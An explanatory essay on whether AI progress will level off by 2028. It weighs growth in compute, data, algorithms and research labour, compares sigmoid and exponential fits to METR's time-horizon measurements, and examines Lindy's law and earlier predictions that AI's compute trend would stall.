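# Will AI progress level off soon? The argument from several growing inputs

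## The argument and the terms it uses

Forecasters disagree about whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will soon level off. For more than a decade, developers have trained each generation of AI models with more computing power, more data and better methods than the one before, and the models have become far more capable. Some observers expect this rapid improvement to end soon because nothing can grow at a constant percentage rate forever. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" but argues that this doesn't tell us when the slowdown will come. Other observers reply that AI progress depends on several inputs, all of them growing fast, and that a levelling-off in the next couple of years would require all of them to stall at about the same time.

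### Exponential and sigmoid growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage in each unit of time. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly exponential, then slows as it approaches a maximum, called its ceiling. Bacteria in a laboratory dish are the textbook example, because they multiply at a steady rate until they run out of room.

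The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve, which has the formula

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start and m is the midpoint, the date at which x reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to K·e^(r(t − m)), which is ordinary exponential growth. Long after the midpoint that term shrinks towards zero and x settles near K. In between, the percentage growth rate at any moment equals r(1 − x/K), so it falls steadily as the curve uses up the distance to its ceiling.

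The table compares two invented quantities that start at about 1 and at first double every year. The logistic one has a ceiling of 1,024 and reaches half of that in year 10.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic as a share of exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 98% |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 94% |
| 8 | 256 | 205 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 50% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 819 | 20% |
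| 16 | 65,536 | 1,008 | 1.5% |

For the first four years the two columns differ by less than 2 per cent, so someone with slightly imprecise measurements couldn't tell them apart. By year 16 one is 65 times the other.

The midpoint of a logistic curve is also its inflection point, where growth per year stops rising and begins to fall. Half of the total rise is still to come at that point, though it is easy to mistake the slowdown for a plateau. In the table, the logistic quantity gains 307 in the two years before its inflection point and 307 in the two years after it, more than in any earlier two-year stretch. Evidence that AI has passed an inflection point would therefore not be evidence that improvement is about to stop.

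### The four inputs

Compute is computing power, most commonly measured as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) gives figures of about 700,000 operations for the Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, and an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros) for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Training compute has recently grown more than fourfold a year, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a survey of evidence on near-term progress that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026. Researchers also need experiment compute, which they use to test ideas before a large training run.

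Data is the material a model learns from. Language models at first learned mostly from internet text. Developers now add material that models produce, such as math solutions that a program has checked.

Algorithms are the methods a model uses to turn compute and data into skill. Algorithmic efficiency improves when a model needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed has fallen about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Multiplying this yearly gain by the yearly growth in training compute gives the growth in effective compute, about twelvefold a year.

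Research labour is the work of the people who devise and test new methods, and increasingly of the AI systems that help them. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, though not all of them do research. Research labour raises capability through the other inputs, as researchers find better algorithms, produce better data or make larger training runs possible.

These inputs produce capability, which is harder to measure. One widely cited measure is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The tasks come mainly from software work. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of a few seconds, and by September 2026 the best models had time horizons of more than 16 hours.

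### Slowing down, stalling and stopping

People who talk about a "wall" or a "plateau" often conflate three events: an input stops growing, capability grows more slowly than before, or capability reaches a ceiling after which further effort brings almost nothing. Here, "stall" means that a growth rate falls well below its recent trend and stays there. This is the milder and more likely version of each of the first two events, and a quantity that stalls can keep rising for years.

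A simple formula shows how far apart a slower input and a capability ceiling can be. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the growth rate of the time horizon moves in proportion to the growth rate of compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose that compute had been growing fourfold a year, or two doublings, while the time horizon doubled every four months. If compute growth then fell to one doubling a year, a severe stall, the formula would have the time horizon double every eight months. The length of tasks that models can handle would still almost triple each year. The formula would produce a flat line only if compute stopped growing altogether, and even that would not be a ceiling, because capability could start rising again as soon as compute did. The proportionality is an assumption,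 but it helps guard against treating a slowdown in one input as proof that AI has peaked.

Keeping these events separate reconciles two publications from 2026, one about inputs and the other about capability. Stanford University convenes an expert panel every five years for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. In November the panel concluded that new high-quality data is running short and that adding ever more compute and data has become too expensive, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. It expects further gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford HAI, the institute that hosts the panel, describes capabilities as advancing quickly.

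### The argument from several inputs

People have argued for years that AI progress will not level off soon, usually in a sentence or two of a blog post, interview or company essay. The full argument follows, with "soon" meaning by the end of 2028.

1. The capability of AI systems depends on several inputs: compute, data, algorithms and research labour.
2. Each of these inputs is growing and has room to grow further.
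3. The inputs are independent enough that a stall in one would leave the others going.
4. Capability will keep following the inputs as they grow.

Conclusion: capability is unlikely to level off soon.

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, comes close to stating all of this. It lists growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency, the number of models that companies can run, and the length of tasks that models can do. It argues that very rapid growth will follow unless several trends that have been steady for about a decade stop, and that even a fivefold slowdown would leave progress explosive. But the essay claims less than the conclusion above. It accepts that returns may diminish and progress may plateau, and argues only that nobody has good reason to be confident of a stall. A reader can accept that and still think a stall by 2028 is fairly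 likely.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, makes a more confident version of the argument. His employer has a large financial stake in the answer. A passage headed "The Collision of Exponentials" in Suleyman (2026), *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, describes faster chips, faster memory, better connections between chips and unprecedented investment as trends that "combine and reinforce each other". He expects effective compute to grow another thousandfold by the end of 2028. An earlier forum essay, *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, multiplies together the trends in algorithms, budgets and hardware.

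Both essays raise the problem of how to count inputs. Chips, memory, networks and budgets are all parts of one input, compute, and a shortage of money or electricity could hold back all of them. Ten exponential trends are no safer a basis for the argument than two if eight of the ten depend on the same budget. Suleyman's claim that the trends reinforce each other is also hard to reconcile with the premise that they are independent, since a slowdown in one may then slow the others.

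The strength of the argument depends on whether progress levels off when one input stalls or only when all four do. As an invented example, suppose each input has a one-in-five chance of stalling by the end of 2028, independently of the others. The probability that all four stall is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, and the probability that at least one stalls is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. The argument is therefore very strong if all four must stall, but a levelling-off is more likely than not if one stall is enough. If the four inputs share one cause, so that they stall together or not at all, both probabilities become 20 per cent.

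Even if the inputs are independent, therefore, the conclusion follows only if those that keep growing can make up for the one that has stalled. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one can replace the other, and complements when a shortage of one limits what the other can do. In Henshall's article, Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research organisation Epoch AI, relied on substitution when he doubted that a shortage of text would halt progress. He expected developers to find ways around it, for instance by using lower-quality text, and thought researchers could shift from saving compute to saving data.

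### The case for an early levelling-off

Hartmann's 2023 essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* is an early attempt to name a limit for every input. Hartmann, who holds a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argued that compute depends on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which was already slowing. Algorithms, in Hartmann's view, improve most at the beginning. Methods for sorting a list, for example, improved greatly between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, but only slightly since then. Hartmann also argued that data was running out, because developers had already used much of what people have written and because models need exponentially more data for each equal gain in performance.

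Hartmann argued that AI's ability to produce new knowledge for itself is limited because hypotheses need testing in the physical world, which is slow, and a simulation contains only what its makers already know. Chess and Go are exceptions because the simulated game is the real game. The essay adds that the world's unpredictability would restrict what even a very intelligent system could do.

The essay's central argument treats the limits as complements. More compute is useful only with more data, so without new data, exponential growth in compute and algorithms would produce today's models faster rather than produce better ones. Predicting continued exponential growth means predicting that no constraint will bind, while for a sceptic "one is enough". This reverses the argument from several inputs, because each additional input that progress depends on is another way for it to fail.

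Hartmann, however, was arguing against a runaway leap to superintelligence, and the essay's proposed ceiling is high, roughly the level of a brilliant person who has all human knowledge in mind. The claim that exponential growth will end is also weaker than the claim that progress will level off soon. Readers commenting on the essay pointed out that humans learn from far less data than language models do, which suggests that much better algorithms exist, and Hartmann agreed that the limit on algorithms was the weakest of the set. The point about Moore's law leaves out rising spending, the main source of growth in training compute. According to 80,000 Hours' survey, spending multiplied training compute by about 2.5 a year, while faster chips and their better adaptation to AI work each multiplied it by about 1.3.

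That correction also suggests a better sceptical argument, which doesn't depend on a nearby physical limit. If spending drives most of the growth, the growth will last only as long as companies can keep multiplying their budgets, and disappointed investors would cut funding for chips, experiments, data and hiring at the same time. *Slowdown After 2028* holds that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. Past gains in capability may also be weaker evidence of continued progress than they seem. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that recent gains came in two waves, the first from scaling up models and data and the second from training models to reason. They model each wave as a sigmoid, and argue that progress looked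 exponential because the second wave arrived as the first was flattening, and that it will level off without another breakthrough.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for language models, questions the link between inputs and capability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that the time horizon covers only software tasks and counts a 50 per cent success rate as mastery. He also attributes much of the recent gain to added tools, such as code interpreters and verification, rather than to larger models. If he is right, the rise in task lengths is poor evidence that more compute and data will keep improving general ability.

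Not all of these sceptics forecast a plateau by 2028. Ge and colleagues come closest. They fit a curve with an inflection point in June 2025, but they call continued exponential growth plausible and present their curve as a challenge to others' forecasts.

### Later slowdown, and acceleration

A third group accepts most of the argument for the next two years but rejects it for the years after. 80,000 Hours expects the drivers of progress to last until at least 2028 and then to meet shortages of chips, electricity and researchers around 2030. It expects progress to slow gradually at that point unless AI can by then do much of the research itself. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one reason for the timing, which is that the largest data centres take years to build. In this group's view, the inputs can all have room to grow until 2028 but little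 room by 2032.

Others expect progress to speed up, because AI systems that do AI research would add to the supply of research labour and so produce better systems. 80,000 Hours gives very roughly 40 per cent to a scenario in which AI with transformative effects arrives within a few years, partly through this feedback. Even optimists disagree about how strong the feedback is. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data indicate to sustain itself.

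## What a curve's past can show about where it will flatten

If AI progress were about to level off, the curve of past progress might already be bending. Analysts have looked for a bend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Ge and colleagues found one in mid-2025, while METR sees none, though both used nearly the same measurements. They could disagree because the early part of an S-shaped curve shows very little about its ceiling.

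### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

The logistic curve in the previous section started at 1, doubled every year at first and had a ceiling of 1,024. The table compares it with a curve that is the same except that its ceiling is ten times as high.

| Year | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 10,240 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 60.2 | 63.6 | 1.06 |
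| 8 | 205 | 250 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 512 | 931 | 1.82 |
| 12 | 819 | 2,926 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1,008 | 8,856 | 8.8 |

For six years the two curves stay within 6 per cent of each other. Even in year 10, when the lower curve passes its inflection point, the upper one is less than twice as high. METR's figures for recent models are uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, so no single measurement up to year 10 could show which ceiling was right. A long series of measurements would help, but only for the last few would the curves be far enough apart to matter.

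The formula for the logistic curve shows where the difficulty comes from. At any moment, the curve has fallen below the exponential it started on by a fraction equal to x/K, its current value divided by its ceiling. An analyst can turn this round and estimate the ceiling as

K = x ÷ (fractional shortfall below the exponential)

Suppose the measured shortfall is 5 per cent, give or take 5 percentage points. The ceiling could then be ten times the present value, or there could be no ceiling. The analyst also has to estimate the exponential from the same early data, and a slightly lower starting growth rate would explain the whole shortfall without a ceiling.

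### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, with access to software tools.

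From the successes and failures METR estimates how a model's chance of success p falls as the task length t grows. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the relation as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly longer tasks defeat it. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. This relation is itself a logistic curve, but it describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths and implies nothing about the shape of progress over the years. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in the calculation, so the exponential growth in time horizons is an observation and not something the method builds in.

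METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. Its author expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, made up a sizable share of compute spending.

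By November 2026 that slowdown had not appeared. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with a set of longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

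The doubling time is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between professionals would shift them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. However, the slope would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

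### A sigmoid fitted to the same measurements

Ge and colleagues used METR's time horizons for 15 models, each among the best when it came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d the release date, γ the ceiling and σ the standard S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a sigmoid, but had reported an inflection point far in the future.

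The sigmoid's mean squared error is 27.4, against 339.9 for METR's exponential. If the time horizons are in minutes, which the paper doesn't specify, the typical miss is about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. But the comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising the squared error in the time horizon and then scored both curves by that error, whereas METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the time horizon. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and nobody tested either curve on models it hadn't been fitted to.

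Fitting a curve to the time horizon itself, rather than to its logarithm, gives the newest models almost all the influence. METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes and GPT-5's, at first, at 137 minutes. A curve that predicts twice the measured value is off by 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 137 for GPT-5. When the fit squares these errors, the one for GPT-5 counts almost 1,200 times as much as the one for GPT-4, and millions of times as much as the one for GPT-2, which has a time horizon of a few seconds. If the curve is fitted to the logarithm, all three errors count equally.

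Whether to fit the curve to the times themselves or to their logarithms depends on how the measurement errors behave. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 10.4. The error is thus roughly proportional to the value, which favours logarithms, since a fit in minutes or hours gives the most weight to the points with the largest absolute errors. Only about eight of the 15 models come from the era of models trained to reason, too few to fix the ceiling of a curve with three free parameters. This weakens the argument for fitting the times directly, which is that reasoning models began a new era and older models are no guide to it.

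Ge and colleagues' second model puts their two waves, scaling and then reasoning, into a formula:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here b is the capability of the underlying language model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. When both are sigmoids, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. The paper also proves that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep looking exponential until the last of them flattens.

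This second model has an error of 203.7 with sigmoids and 2,874.7 when both components grow exponentially, which Ge and colleagues take as support for the sigmoids. But the exponential version includes METR's curve as the special case where reasoning adds nothing. If both had been fitted to optimize the same measure, the more flexible model's error could not have exceeded the 339.9 of METR's curve, yet it is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component models to the raw successes and failures, so the errors in their table depend heavily on what each curve was fitted to optimize. These errors are a poor guide to which shape is right, and Ge and colleagues write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own".

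### The fitted ceiling and the models that followed

Even so, the fit implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original estimates for the models of that period: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August. The fitted value at the inflection point in early June was therefore probably between one and a half and two hours, which puts the ceiling at three to four hours.

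METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 just after the data of Ge and colleagues end, and the model already exceeded that, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The table counts a working week as 40 hours.

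| Model | METR's estimate published | Time horizon | Multiple of a four-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 6 h | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 h | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | 10 |

Any one of these figures could be well off. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so even the bottom is above four hours. METR's change of tasks does not close the gap either. It raised GPT-5 from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours, and the same adjustment would raise the implied ceiling only to between four and a little over five hours. For the newest models, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated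 30 to 40 hours from Anthropic's internal index of capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces his estimate but holds that such figures greatly overstate what AI can do in real research work.

Growth rates support the same conclusion. A logistic curve at its inflection point grows at half its original percentage rate, so if the inflection had come in June 2025, the doubling time would by then have been twice its original length and still rising. Instead it fell from about seven months to about four or less. On Lee's figures, the best time horizon rose from 3 hours in August 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is two doublings in six months. Lee cautions that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, but the artefact would have to be very large to hide the slowdown that the sigmoid implies.

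The two-component model does somewhat better because it puts the inflection for reasoning in June 2026. From that date, reasoning can at most double its contribution, and so can the base, which is already past its own inflection. The time horizon could therefore rise less than fourfold. Ge and colleagues report that their projection stays close to METR's until early July 2026. A seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5's original estimate gives about 7 hours by then, so the ceiling would be under 28 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is above that ceiling, but by less than a factor of two, which is within the usual error for such long tasks.

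There could still be a ceiling even though these particular ones failed. Refitting the sigmoid with the models of 2026 could give a later, higher inflection point that fits all the data so far.

### Why METR rejects a logistic trend

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic trend. It has seen no evidence that growth is slowing, and it warns that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). The lack of a slowdown is evidence only against low ceilings, because a high one would not visibly slow growth yet. The sensitivity to small differences is a reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, including a very high one.

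METR's measurements have also become least reliable where a slowdown would now show up. In May 2026 METR added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. Long tasks are also expensive to time. A statistician who works with METR noted in a forum discussion that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from humans who had completed them. METR relied on estimates for the rest. The statistician recalled that when METR had both an estimate and a measured time for a task, only about 60 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The November update added longer tasks, but its full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

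The scale is uneven further down as well. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. GPT-4's 4 minutes and the 40 minutes of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, lie near either end of this range, so part of the rapid rise in those years came from the choice of scale. Growth in the time horizon should then have slowed once models had passed this range, unless ability was rising faster, but it did not slow.

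### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares possible curve shapes more evenly by fitting them all in the same way. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and exam questions' difficulties together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it, but tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty.

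The author then let ability change over time along four paths. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon, a quadratic curve means accelerating growth, a power law can curve upward or downward, and a sigmoid eventually levels off. This sigmoid differs from the curve of Ge and colleagues because it describes ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon. All four paths fitted about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart. The table gives the average forecast date for each threshold, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, associates the 125-year threshold with AI that can automate coding.

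| Path of ability | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The data can't be used to choose among these rows. As the author puts it, "Your priors rule here." Even the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The author also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date, but fitting it to the data did not change the date assumed at the outset. The measurements are therefore as little help in predicting a runaway acceleration as in predicting a plateau.

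A METR researcher replied that including older models, going back to GPT-2, would narrow the choice, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record best. The author refitted all four paths with the older models included, but the paths' scores moved closer together, and no smooth curve fit a visible kink in 2024 well. The power law was free to bend downwards, but its best fit bent upwards, which is some evidence against a slowdown already under way. That is hard to reconcile with gradually fading growth, but a sigmoid whose ceiling is still some way off remains possible.

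### How soon an unseen ceiling could matter

When growth is this fast, a curve can flatten soon even if its ceiling is far above the present level. Suppose that the time horizon follows a logistic curve in hours, with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, and that the present 40 hours is a tenth of the ceiling. The growth rate would so far have fallen by only a tenth. That is too little to detect, because the LessWrong analysis gives a 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the doubling time. The curve would still pass its inflection point in late 2027 and reach 90 per cent of its ceiling, or 360 hours (nine working weeks), by October 2028. A ceiling ten times higher would delay both dates by only a year. A smooth record up to November 2026 therefore cannot rule out a levelling-off by the end of 2028.

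A slowdown would also take time to confirm. If the doubling time went from 3.6 to 7.2 months tomorrow, it would be about seven months before the time horizon was a factor of two below its old trend, which is roughly the uncertainty in a single model's result.

Curve fitting is much better at ruling out ceilings that models have already passed than at predicting later ones. It has ruled out the three-to-four-hour ceiling implied by the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues, but it gives no reason to expect a ceiling at ten working weeks rather than a thousand, or any ceiling at all. Such a reason would have to come from outside the curve, such as from a limit on chips, money or data, or the record of how long comparable trends have lasted.

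## How long trends last, and the record of predicting their end

When the data don't show where a trend will level off, a forecaster can study the process behind it or ask how long trends of that kind usually last. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends trying these in that order. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast the end of an epidemic. AI is harder to forecast this way because forecasters know what a data centre costs but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of data, or why scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's scale and its performance, hold. For anyone who distrusts every model of the process, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that, without other information, one should expect a thing to last about as long again as it already has. He calculates that, by this rule, the AI trend has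 a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years.

### Where the 22 per cent comes from

The law takes its name from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen, and an anecdote about predicting how long comedians' careers will last. In its usual form, the chance that something t years old lasts at least x more years is

t / (t + x)

Alexander counts from 2019, a common date for the start of the "scaling era", so t is 7. The trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 2/9 chance, or 22 per cent, of ending sooner. The median forecast is seven more years, equal to the trend's current age. The mean is infinite because the probability of survival falls so slowly over long periods. The trend has a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 70 years and a 1 per cent chance of lasting another 700.

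Alexander also writes that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it has already, which sounds like a claim about the mean. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that the mean and the median can't both equal the present age. Making the mean equal it requires squaring the formula, which raises the chance that AI's trend ends within two years to 40 per cent. The choice of start date affects the estimate even more.

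| Start of the trend | Age in late 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, if the median equals the age | The same, if the mean equals the age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning takes off | 14 years | 12.5% | 23% |
| 2019, the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024, first reasoning models | 2.2 years | 48% | 73% |

Elsewhere in the essay, Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape. That favours the bottom row, because *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a faster trend that began in 2024. But a trend can change shape by speeding up again as well as by slowing down. The 48 per cent covers both, and Lindy's law doesn't show how to divide it between them.

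### When the rule applies

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in *Nature* in 1993. He reasoned that an observer has no reason to think he is seeing something at a special moment in its life. The present is therefore as likely to fall in the first half of that life as in the second, so the thing has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, Gott had used this reasoning to give it even odds of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Ord describes two larger tests. Of the 44 New York plays running on the day Gott's article appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95 per cent intervals, and 94 per cent of the 313 world leaders then in power left office within theirs. However, these intervals are very wide. For a seven-year-old trend, the 95 per cent interval would run from about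 nine weeks to 273 more years.

The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that such tests prove little. In any group of things of all ages, about half will be in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a particular one, whose age you know, has an even chance of doubling that age. Caves found six dogs more than ten years old and offered Gott a bet of $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not reach twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six. Caves shows that once the age is known, the formula is right only for someone whose earlier beliefs about the lifetime involved no typical length of time. Anyone who can name such a length, like the normal lifespan of a dog, should use it instead.

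AI progress has several timescales of this kind, including how long it takes to build a data centre and how many years budgets can keep multiplying before they take up a large share of the economy. By Caves's standard, Lindy's law is therefore a poor guide to AI for anyone who has looked into the inputs.

Ord gives a derivation that is more favourable to the rule. Suppose that a trend has the same risk of ending every year, but the size of that risk is unknown. Each year that the trend survives is evidence that the risk is small. After n years without an end, a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2). For a seven-year-old trend, that is 1/9 in the first year and 1/10 in the second, or 20 per cent over both, close to Alexander's figure. This doesn't require the trend to become sturdier with age, and a version of the rule still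 holds if the yearly risk rises gradually. The rule fails if the risk rises exponentially, as it does for ageing humans. The risk could well rise that way for a trend that needs several times as much money each year, in which case 22 per cent is too low.

### Predictions that a trend was about to stall

Alexander supports his default with three cases in which forecasters projected a levelling-off too early. The first is birth rates. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling rates would flatten, but in most of the countries concerned they kept falling. Alexander doesn't explain the UN's reasoning, except to joke that its forecasters felt the decline had gone far enough. The second is solar power. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed new installations levelling off, but they kept growing at the same rate. The agency bases its main scenarios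 on policies that governments have already adopted or announced, so they are not quite predictions. The third is the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons.

Predictions of a stall in AI itself go back at least to 2018, when OpenAI published the analysis *AI and Compute*. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable systems were near. Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post revised in February 2019. He argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. He pointed to drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed level. Barring major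 changes, he expected AI progress to slow "pretty soon".

Lohn and Musser (2022), then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raised the same worry in *AI and Compute* and estimated dates. They calculated that if the trend continued, training the largest model would cost more than the US economy produces in a year by June 2026, and that even a rapid fall in the price of compute would postpone this only to May 2027. By the end of 2025, training one model would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Large models also had to be spread over so many chips that traffic between the chips was becoming a bottleneck. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at most, and had perhaps broken already.

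The prediction that growth in compute would slow was right. On the old trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed 86 septillion operations. GPT-4, which came out 15 months later, took about a quarter of that. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described compute for the largest models as "climbing at a reduced rate" in the early 2020s, and it has since grown closer to fourfold a year than elevenfold.

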